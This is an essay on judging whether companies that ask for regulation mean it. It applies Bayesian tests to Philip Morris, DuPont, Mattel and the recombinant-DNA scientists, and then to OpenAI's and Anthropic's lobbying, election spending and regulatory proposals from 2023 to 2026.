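The securitisation staff did not sell early, and they bought more often than the analysts near the top of the market. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the researchers still found that securitisation staff made about 7 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have arisen by chance. The gap with the analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than around New York.

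These choices cost the staff money. Cheng and colleagues estimated each person's return on homes and cash over the whole period, and found that the securitisation staff earned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts after adjusting for age. About 2.7 points of this came from the homes they bought and sold after the start of 2000. Measured by those trades alone, staff who sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than staff who bought them, although the sellers might have been expected to know best what the securities contained.

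This is strong evidence that the average manager did not foresee the crash, but it doesn't show whether their mistake was motivated. Bénabou's model of denial could explain why the sellers were so confident, but optimistic people may also have been more likely to take selling jobs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even someone who weighed all the evidence rationally might have missed the bubble. They also couldn't see whether managers had made other investments that would pay off if house prices fell, though such investments were difficult to arrange. The managers were not risky borrowers, so they may have known that particular loans were bad while trusting that house prices overall would hold.

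An observer would apply the test to the battery maker by asking which batteries its executives keep at home. The test works badly for a danger that nobody can escape alone. Someone who expects a disaster to strike everybody gains little by selling a house or moving away, so ordinary behaviour is not evidence of disbelief. The test also works only while people don't expect anyone to look, because a rich executive can easily afford a conspicuous gesture once reporters start checking.

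### Combining the evidence

An observer can combine several test results with Bayes' rule. The observer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the products so they add up to 100 percent. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Insincere | Sincere | Motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 30% | 30% |
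| Chance that the company's favoured rule would hurt rivals | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability after learning that it would | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Chance that support would survive an exemption for small rivals | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability after support survives | 21% | 36% | 43% |

In the first step, 0.4 × 0.9 is 0.36, and the other two products are 0.15 and 0.24. All three add up to 0.75, and 0.36 is 48 percent of that. The evidence that the rule would hurt rivals raises the probability of insincerity only from 40 to 48 percent, because sincere companies often favour such rules too. They tend to propose precautions they already take, and fixed costs usually burden small firms more. Profit from a rule is therefore weak evidence of insincerity, although many accusations rely on little else.

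The exemption matters more. If the company maintains its support after the exemption, the probability that it is insincere falls from 48 to 21 percent. If it drops its support, the probabilities are 70 percent for insincerity, 7 percent for sincerity and 23 percent for motivated belief.

By the end, the observer can be 79 percent sure that the executives believe what they say, but has learned little about why they believe it. Sincere and motivated belief started out equally likely and are now at 36 and 43 percent. Suppose the observer then finds that the founders held the same view before they could profit from it, and puts the chance of this at 20 percent for an insincere company, 60 percent for a sincere one and 40 percent for a motivated one. The probabilities become 10 percent for insincerity, 50 percent for sincere belief and 40 percent for motivated belief, which is still a serious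 possibility.

These two hypotheses are hard to separate because executives who believe in a danger will make similar sacrifices however they came to believe in it. But how they came to believe in it should affect how they respond to evidence that the danger is smaller than they thought. An observer could ask the battery maker to state now how low the fire rate would have to fall before it dropped its proposal, and then see whether it keeps its word.

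The answer also depends on how well a company can game the tests. If an insincere battery maker expected the bill to fail anyway, it might keep supporting the amended version half the time instead of a fifth. The probability of insincerity after the second step would then be 41 percent, still the highest of the three. Multiplying the results also assumes that the tests are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. A company that plans its public image might delay a product, publish its founder's early essays and endorse an amendment in the same month. If one publicity plan would explain all three gestures, an observer should treat them as a single piece of evidence.

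## Checking the tests on past cases where the documents came out

Philip Morris, DuPont and Mattel each asked for or accepted new rules on their own products, and critics accused all three of doing it for profit. Later evidence lets us check whether the tests would have given the right answer at the time. The evidence is best for Philip Morris, because a legal settlement opened its files. DuPont's officials talked to researchers. For Mattel, we have lobbying reports and agency records, but no internal memos about what its executives wanted.

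### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris, the largest of the companies, then began campaigning for FDA regulation. It said that clear rules would be good for its business and would help ensure that only informed adults smoked.

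An observer in 2001 already had reasons to doubt Philip Morris. The company had reversed its position without any new discovery about smoking to explain the change. It wanted to keep the labels "light" and "ultra light", and to bar the FDA from removing all nicotine or making cigarettes taste bad. When the National Cancer Institute reported in November 2001 that light cigarettes were no safer, Philip Morris refused to drop the labels. California Healthline's *Philip Morris Wants FDA Tobacco Regulation* quotes a lobbyist for the American Lung Association who thought the company was trying to improve its image while getting regulations "written to its liking".

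The company's files support that suspicion. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, analysed about 3,000 documents that became public through the industry's 1998 settlement with 46 states. In March 2001 a senior vice president, Steve Parrish, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate corporation. A company poll that month found that 50 percent of adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, but only 35 percent did once they knew it supported FDA regulation. Its bad image had been hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. In its court defence, the company also cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed.

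Philip Morris began to change its mind before the Supreme Court ruled. Landman describes a confidential 1998 paper in which a company lawyer, Mark Berlind, recommended supporting regulation to maintain the status quo. The company was therefore fighting the FDA in court while its lawyers considered asking for FDA rules.

Philip Morris's frankness about its own interests was partly a product of research. The company tested explanations for its new position on 12 focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones. An observer who trusted the company more because it admitted to self-interest would have been responding to a tested message. Its admission that smoking is addictive deserves similar caution. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, tobacco companies had long feared that such an admission would help people sue them, but after the 1998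 settlement Philip Morris's leaders came to see it as useful.

Rival companies' opposition was also useful to Philip Morris. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that it was "actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because the bill would then look less friendly to tobacco. SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* quotes a memo on the benefit of standing apart from competitors as "a good corporate citizen".

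Philip Morris privately set a limit on its support for regulation. In 2000 its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that a draft Senate bill would repeal a clause that courts had read as blocking some lawsuits against tobacco companies. He told the Senate staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill that repealed it. The company's public white paper on regulation did not mention the clause.

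McDaniel and Malone conclude that Philip Morris acted mainly to improve its image. Their search may have exaggerated this motive, because one of their three initial search terms was "societal alignment", the company's own name for its plan to look responsible. They also found only 115 documents from 2003 and none from 2004, the year the company backed a stricter bill alongside several health groups. They thought the company probably knew the 2004 bill would fail, as it did. But the company kept supporting this kind of regulation until Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009, so its support was not just for show.

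| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2000–2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Text and pictures on the top half of both sides, though a court struck down the first pictures |
| "Light" labels | Allowed | Banned |
| Nicotine | No power to remove it entirely | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Taste | No power to make cigarettes unappealing | No such limit |
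| "Reduced risk" products | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population, including people who might start or quit |
| Clause blocking some lawsuits | Kept | Mostly kept |

Philip Morris lost on several of these points and supported the Act anyway. Its support would look sincere if the only test were whether it survived amendments, but the amendments left some of the company's advantages in place. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, while newer ones needed the FDA's permission. Limits on advertising also make it harder for a small brand to catch up with a famous one. Two smaller rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act after Philip Morris's main brand.

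Philip Morris did not gain the predicted monopoly. It sold about half of all American cigarettes in both 2009 and 2019, and its share has slipped since. Without the Act it might have lost market share sooner, but the FDA did not extend its rules to e-cigarettes until 2016, when they were already serious competition.

The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 11 percent in 2023, or roughly 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with 0.5 a year between 1965 and 2009. The Act may have helped, but so may a large rise in the federal cigarette tax in 2009 and the spread of e-cigarettes. The FDA has been slow to use its strongest power, and did not formally propose a low limit on nicotine until January 2025. Major health groups nevertheless preferred the Act to no federal regulation, and they seem to have been right. If the company's influence made the law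 worse than it should have been, the result was weak capture.

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of the American capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked for a delay of two or three years and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study critical of the company, cites a 1975 trade magazine in which DuPont's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

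In 1980 DuPont helped set up a lobby group to resist wider limits on CFCs, and the company soon stopped paying for research on substitutes. British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. That September the company endorsed international limits. It supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required countries to halve production by about the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

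DuPont said it had simply followed the science. One official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the 1988 decision during the week it was made. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give profit a much larger role. After American consumers and regulators turned against CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, producers had too many factories, and the two main CFCs earned them little. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. At five times the price, revenue would rise by two-thirds even if DuPont sold only a third as much. But customers would not pay that much unless governments restricted the cheaper CFCs.

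Management had weighed the commercial case in 1986, and an observer in 1988 who didn't know this and counted the end of CFC production as a sacrifice would have been badly misled. For the same reason, the statement that nobody discussed money that week could be literally true and still misleading.

Profit doesn't explain the timing by itself, though. The old CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont already knew of possible substitutes, yet it kept opposing new limits for years. Science doesn't explain it either, because in September 1986 researchers had not yet established that chlorine caused the hole. The threat of American regulation helps explain the timing. Steed and the head of the lobby group thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. *Clean Air Warrior*, an account by NRDC, an environmental group that had sued the government over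 CFCs, says that limits in the United States alone would have put American producers at a disadvantage. A treaty would also bind their European rivals.

DuPont's later behaviour suggests a motivated belief. Some of its substitutes for CFCs, called HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. When environmental groups proposed to restrict HCFCs, a DuPont official advised Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. A year later, DuPont executives urged the government to end CFC production sooner. The company treated evidence against its old product as urgent but asked for patience with the new one. It did have a real argument, that customers without HCFCs would keep using CFCs for longer, and by 1991 it had accepted limits on the most harmful HCFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe also relied partly on DuPont officials, who may have remembered their reasons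 selectively.

The treaty served the public very well. In 2022 the scientists who advise its members expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. DuPont did less well than it had hoped, because electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that didn't need its chemicals, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs. A charge of capture best fits a smaller decision, the governments' refusal to make companies license the new technology to developing countries that wanted it. This protected DuPont and a few other large producers from competition, though compulsory licences might also have discouraged the investment the substitutes required.

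### Mattel and the testing of toys

In June 2007 the president of the American toy industry's trade association praised voluntary standards because they avoided "the slow, bureaucratic processes of governments", according to *Senate Hearing 110-261*. Mattel, the country's largest toymaker, then had to recall large numbers of toys. Its six lead-related recalls that year covered more than two million. By September the association had changed its position. Krauskopf (2007), in *Congress Looks Into Mattel After Toy Recalls; Toymakers Call For Safety Tests*, cited a report that the association's board wanted the government to make companies hire independent laboratories.

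A sceptic could have noted that testing is largely a fixed cost, which burdens small firms most. But the industry also had an innocent commercial reason to want testing, because lead paint in one company's toys frightens parents away from every company's toys. Time described an industry so worried about Christmas that it offered to pay for the tests itself. In a press release that month about its chief executive's testimony to Congress, Mattel promised more inspections and outside audits but did not ask for a law (Mattel, 2007).

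The law, which Congress passed in 2008, required independent tests of products for children aged 12 and under, but it let manufacturers use their own laboratories if the Consumer Product Safety Commission approved them. To qualify, a laboratory had to protect children at least as well as an independent one and shield its results from pressure by the company. Claims Journal (2009) reported that Mattel had pushed hard for this exception and had spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008. The Commission then voted 3 to 0 to approve seven Mattel laboratories, the first to qualify, and did not issue a press release. Critics found it absurd that the company behind many of the recalls could test its own toys while small competitors had to pay outsiders. Mattel replied that its testers could test more because they worked close to the production lines.

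The agency's files make the approval look less like a favour. *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009), a staff memorandum to the commissioners, describes how officials reached their recommendation. Four senior staff members compared each application with the conditions in the law and agreed unanimously. They refused two of the laboratories permission to carry out one kind of test. However, they relied largely on manuals, training records and certificates that Mattel had supplied, and such documents can't show whether a tester would report a bad result to the government.

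Small makers did have a hard time. *Saving lives and reducing injuries wisely* (Nord, 2012) cites an estimate that testing could cost a hypothetical small manufacturer 11.7 percent of its revenue, when a typical profit was about 5 percent. Nord was a CPSC commissioner who opposed the testing rule, but the figures came from the agency staff's own analysis, which also warned that the rule could keep new firms out. In CPSC's 2021 *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, an importer put the cost of testing one handmade German doll at $2,350, too much to make the doll worth importing.

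Congress reduced the burden in 2011 by exempting very small producers from some tests, and about 2,300 businesses had registered for the exemption in 2019. Companies could also test a material once and use it in many products. One maker of wooden toys cut its expected bill that way from $1 million per round of tests to about $50,000. The 2021 review found that costs were still significant for many small firms, but that small firms remained the vast majority of businesses in the toy market.

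None of this shows that Mattel set out to hurt its competitors. The exception it lobbied for would have saved it money even if it had none, so the simplest explanation is that it wanted to comply cheaply. The law would also have passed without Mattel's help, because frightened parents were demanding one.

Toys seem to have become safer. According to CPSC's *Global System of Toy Safety Works to Keep Kids Safe*, the agency issued 172 toy recalls in fiscal year 2008, 19 of them for lead, and 31 in 2013, none for lead. The comparison starts just after a scandal, and the same law set much stricter limits on lead, so compulsory testing may explain only part of the drop. If the 2011 exemptions did not make toys more dangerous, the original rule was probably more burdensome than necessary.

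### The biologists who restricted themselves

In the early history of genetic engineering, by contrast, the people who asked for limits were mostly university scientists. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including several leaders of the field, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of recombinant DNA work, which joins DNA from different organisms.

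The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into formal guidelines in 1976.

The signatories had much to lose. They asked for a halt to the most exciting research in their field, where credit goes to whoever publishes first, and could not be sure that rivals would comply. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented a basic method of gene splicing. Stanford applied for a patent on it four months after the letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The restrictions delayed the work that would make the method valuable.

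The scientists also had something to gain, because by regulating themselves they might avoid regulation by others. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. When Congress considered bills on the research in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. In this they resembled a company that accepts a mild rule to prevent a strict one. But in 1974 hardly anyone outside the field was demanding a rule, so the scientists created much of the risk of regulation themselves by speaking up.

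Their response to evidence also counts in their favour. As experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than they had feared, the National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s onward. That conclusion saved researchers trouble, but decades of safe work have since supported it.

### How well the tests worked

The table applies the main tests to each case, using what is known now.

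| Test | Philip Morris | DuPont | Mattel | DNA scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the rule favour its supporters over rivals? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Did they hold the view before it served their interests? | No | Partly; they made a conditional promise and kept it after years of resistance | No sign of it | Yes |
| Did their support survive unwelcome changes? | Yes, except on lawsuits | Yes for CFCs, slowly for HCFCs | Unclear | Yes |
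| Did they lose by it, after subtracting gains? | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, at least at first |
| Did private statements match public ones? | Often not | Partly | Unknown | Largely |
| Did they respond to new evidence? | No, on "light" cigarettes | Yes for CFCs, reluctantly for HCFCs | Not tested | Yes |
| Most likely explanation | A strategy to gain respectability and legal protection | Motivated belief, with a threat of regulation | A wish to comply cheaply | Sincere concern, with some wish to keep control |

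How each group responded to new evidence best separated capture from sincere concern, and observers could see that response without private documents. Philip Morris kept its "light" labels after a major report against them. DuPont abandoned CFCs but defended HCFCs. The biologists restricted their work, then relaxed the restrictions as the evidence changed. But the test works only when clear new evidence appears, and in Mattel's case none did.

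Checking for earlier views also helped, but it would have given much the same result for DuPont's reversal as for Philip Morris's. DuPont had said in the 1970s what kind of evidence would change its mind, and it eventually acted on such evidence. George Weissman, a Philip Morris vice president, had similarly promised in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product harmed consumers. The company went on selling cigarettes long after the evidence was clear.

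The amendment test was most misleading about Philip Morris, whose support survived changes it had earlier resisted. The test would have worked better if observers had known, as the Senate staff who heard Scruggs's threat did, about the one change the company would not accept. Opposition from rivals was also a poor guide. It correctly suggested that the law might favour Philip Morris, but it also made the company look public-spirited, and the company used it to that end.

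The test of who would profit flagged all three companies, even though one of the rules was among the most successful environmental treaties ever. It also missed much of what Philip Morris wanted. An observer looking only for protection from competitors would have calculated the effect on market share and overlooked how a better reputation could help the company in front of a jury.

Each group's motives were a poor guide to the quality of the rule. The treaty DuPont supported was excellent, even though the company's motives were mixed. The biologists' fears were sincere, but they led to guidelines that turned out to be stricter than necessary.

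Four cases, especially famous ones, can't establish how accurate any test is. Researchers can read Philip Morris's files because states sued the tobacco industry, and states sued because they had evidence of serious misconduct. Companies that supported a rule for dull or honest reasons rarely have to open their archives. Cases where the documents came out will therefore include too many insincere companies, and an observer who relied on them would set the starting probability of insincerity too high. Voluntary cooperation may bias the record in the other direction, since a company is more likely to help researchers with a story it is proud of.

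Surviving documents are an incomplete record of what people thought. Most of the Philip Morris papers that McDaniel and Malone studied date from 2000 and 2001, after the settlement had begun to make such files public. Employees who knew that outsiders might read their messages could have saved their frankest remarks for conversation.

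## Applying the tests to AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have not had to open their files as Philip Morris did, so observers have to judge them mostly by their public statements, their requests to lawmakers and how they handle their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful pair to compare because both say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and both have asked governments to regulate it, but they have often disagreed about specific bills.

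### The record on regulation

| Company | Measure | Public position | Lobbying position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal licences for powerful models, 2023 | Asked the Senate for them | Wanted small firms and open-source projects spared | Congress passed no such law |
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022–2024 | Favoured regulation in general | Argued that models like GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves | Became law, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
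| OpenAI | California's SB 1047, 2024 | Preferred federal rules | Opposed it | The governor vetoed it |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Thought the amended bill probably did more good than harm | Asked for weaker enforcement | The governor vetoed it |
| OpenAI | California's SB 53, 2025 | Could "live with it" once it had passed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead | Became law |
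| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed it | Supported it | Became law |
| OpenAI | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed it after the governor signed | Preferred a federal law | Became law in a milder form |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act | Criticised an early version | Helped to pass it, according to its chief executive | Became law in a milder form |
| OpenAI | Federal limits on state AI laws, 2025 | Wanted one national standard | Asked the White House for relief from state rules | Congress rejected the limits twice |
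| Anthropic | Federal limits on state AI laws, 2025 | Wanted a national standard | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Congress rejected the limits twice |
| OpenAI's president | 2026 elections | Favoured light national rules | Helped to fund candidates who agreed | Most of the network's primary candidates won, but it lost its biggest contested race |
| Anthropic | 2026 elections | Favoured stronger safeguards | Gave $20 million to an allied group | The allied network's best-funded candidate lost |

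In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence of any company that broke safety standards. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk. These positions are consistent if one wants licences for powerful future models and thinks GPT-3 harmless, but OpenAI was resisting a rule that was close to becoming law while asking for one that did not exist. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be disastrous.

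SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have needed safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut the models down. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and most of the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After they made many of these changes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill to the end. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including some from OpenAI, publicly asked the governor to sign it.

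SB 53 is much milder. It requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and most of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats against the bill's supporters. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to several of its critics as part of a lawsuit with Elon Musk, and said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them.

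Anthropic did not fully support every state AI bill. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and could expose small companies to large fines, although the bill's sponsors said they had written it to exclude such companies.

Some companies and investors wanted Congress to stop states from making such laws. NOTUS reports that Congress twice rejected the idea in 2025 because members of both parties opposed it. The first time, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill.

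### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. AI groups spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

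The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. According to Stan, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, while Fortune (2026) reports $19 million for all the groups on that side. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and promised not to take cues from either company.

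*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest bet on such a race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. But most candidates the two networks supported in primaries had won, often in districts that one party was sure to hold. Some new members of Congress may therefore feel grateful to an AI donor, but they have not yet voted on anything.

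Anthropic announced its $20 million gift in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated it as election money, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending it on elections. That condition matters less than it seems, because a group that pays for research and advertising with one donor's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei separately gave the network $1 million.

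### Sacks's accusation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known charge of capture on 14 October 2025. Clark had published a post describing AI as a "real and mysterious creature", and Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

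That second claim is hard to defend. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, most of them on subjects like deepfakes and hiring that Anthropic had little to do with. The bill Anthropic endorsed most prominently exempts startups from most of its requirements.

Sacks made a better argument on the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, as quoted by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy site. He said Anthropic may have acted from ideology, but he still called the result capture because a company would need Washington's permission to release a model or sell AI chips abroad, and this "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". Sacks was right that sincere motives don't rule out capture. But no such permission system existed for models, so he was describing what Anthropic might achieve.

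In August 2026 Sacks criticised Amodei's plan for testing models before release, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) summarises Sacks's objection that models would wait in long queues for approval and American developers would fall behind Chinese ones that faced no such delay.

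Sacks could have added that Anthropic asked for stricter regulation as its business grew. In 2024, when OpenAI was far larger, Anthropic asked California to drop plans for a new agency and to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. By June 2026, Anthropic had one of the most capable models on the market and wanted an agency that could block model releases. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same change, because barriers to entry help a market leader more than a challenger. Anthropic's warnings also advertise its products, because a customer who hears that a model could threaten national security may conclude that it is very capable.

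### Anthropic's replies and Amodei's plan

Clark called the October accusation "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on most things. According to The Decoder, Clark compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine and argued that simple rules with thresholds for startups could help everyone. Clark also thought modest rules now could prevent a harsh reaction later, like the one that held back nuclear power. This last argument openly appeals to the industry's interest and would be a reason to support a mild law whether or not AI is dangerous.

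Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He stressed Anthropic's work for the government and argued that harming startups would be foolish because tens of thousands of them buy its models. This reasoning holds for startups that build products on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but not for those that train competing models, which are the ones a regulatory moat would keep out.

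In June 2026 Amodei published a much more ambitious plan. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have made companies spend most of their effort on the wrong precautions. Amodei thought the risks had since become clear, above all because a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had proved so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

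Amodei modelled his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful AI model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or it could authorise and inspect private testers, much as Ball proposed. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release or have the company withdraw it. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. The summary of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, which increase with repeated violations.

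This account explains the change since 2024 as a response to evidence, while the critics attribute it to Anthropic's success. The evidence and the success came in the same two years, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to know what Amodei said privately in 2024 about the conditions for his supporting an agency.

Amodei returned to the subject in August. According to Kahn, he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that whether regulation protects incumbents depends on its content. Kahn defended the plan by pointing out that San Francisco regulates food safety and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is weak because restaurants don't wait months for approval of each new dish.

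Nobody yet has the numbers needed to tell whether queues would form. If ten developers each released four covered models a year, the regulator would have to run 40 tests a year. A team that takes six weeks per test could complete about eight a year, so five teams could keep up. With two teams, the queue would grow by about 24 models a year.

Delaying every company equally would not obviously help Anthropic. If it is four months ahead of a rival and every new model waits three months for approval, it is still four months ahead. It would gain if the rule exempted models already on sale, since rivals would then have to wait before they could release a model to compete with its latest one. Anthropic published its plan in the same week that it put a new model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. But Congress rarely acts within a few months, and by the time a law took effect, it would apply to Anthropic's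 next model too.

### The opposite charge

Other critics think AI companies use safety to avoid regulation. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that tools companies present as protective can also weaken legal limits on the companies. A company may train on artificial data and claim that privacy law no longer applies. It may also develop its own safety tests and persuade officials to adopt them as the standard, so that the government judges companies by criteria the companies set. The tools can have this effect even if they work, since a good safety test can still displace a stricter rule.

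SB 53 fits this description fairly well, because it requires developers to publish and follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. The largest companies had already published such frameworks. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal fits it much less well, because outsiders would do the testing and the government could stop a release.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looks for similar influence in six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, including the one at which Altman proposed licences. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that they shared a story about AI's benefits and inevitability with senators, and used it to make other approaches look impractical or even un-American. The analysis is better evidence of what senators heard than of what they came to believe. Congress passed no major law on frontier AI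 in those years, but it might have failed to agree on one even without the witnesses' influence.

These critics and Sacks accuse the same companies of wanting opposite things. Both could be right about different measures, but an observer can't count Anthropic's support for SB 53 as evidence both that the company wants a barrier to entry and that it wants to escape oversight.

### Who is making the accusations

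Sacks invests in technology companies, and Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that owns shares in many AI startups. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists the AI startup Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway as other donors to Leading the Future. These investors' holdings would be worth less if a law delayed those startups' products. Meta has released open-weight models, and rules on releasing powerful models could restrict what it gives away. It set up its own political committees, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists one that had not yet spent its $45 million.

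Neither the accusers' interests nor Anthropic's settle whether the charge is true. But the accusers' interests do explain why they make it so often and rarely describe campaigns against regulation as capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a network of investors and executives that spends $100 million to block state laws could be attempting capture just as much as a company that asks for licences.

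### Statements from before the companies existed

Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate its development. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents, while working at Google. *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026) points to this long record and concludes that Anthropic means what it says. An insincere company would more likely have started warning about the danger only after it had a product to protect.

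The old statements are better evidence for the danger than for any particular rule. Altman's 2015 essay is consistent with his 2023 testimony, but not with his 2025 warning that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. AI models had become much more capable by then, which should have strengthened the case for licences. Competition had also increased, especially from China, and a new administration disliked regulation. Altman may honestly have decided that America could no longer risk the delay. But an insincere company would also have asked for licences when they were popular but unlikely to be adopted, and changed its position when the politics changed.

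### Exemptions for small firms

A company trying to keep out startups would resist exemptions for small competitors, or accept a threshold low enough to cover them. On this test, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI behaved like such a company. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup with revenue of $300 million and a research budget of $600 million would be exempt however powerful its model was. OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked the Senate in 2023 to spare small companies.

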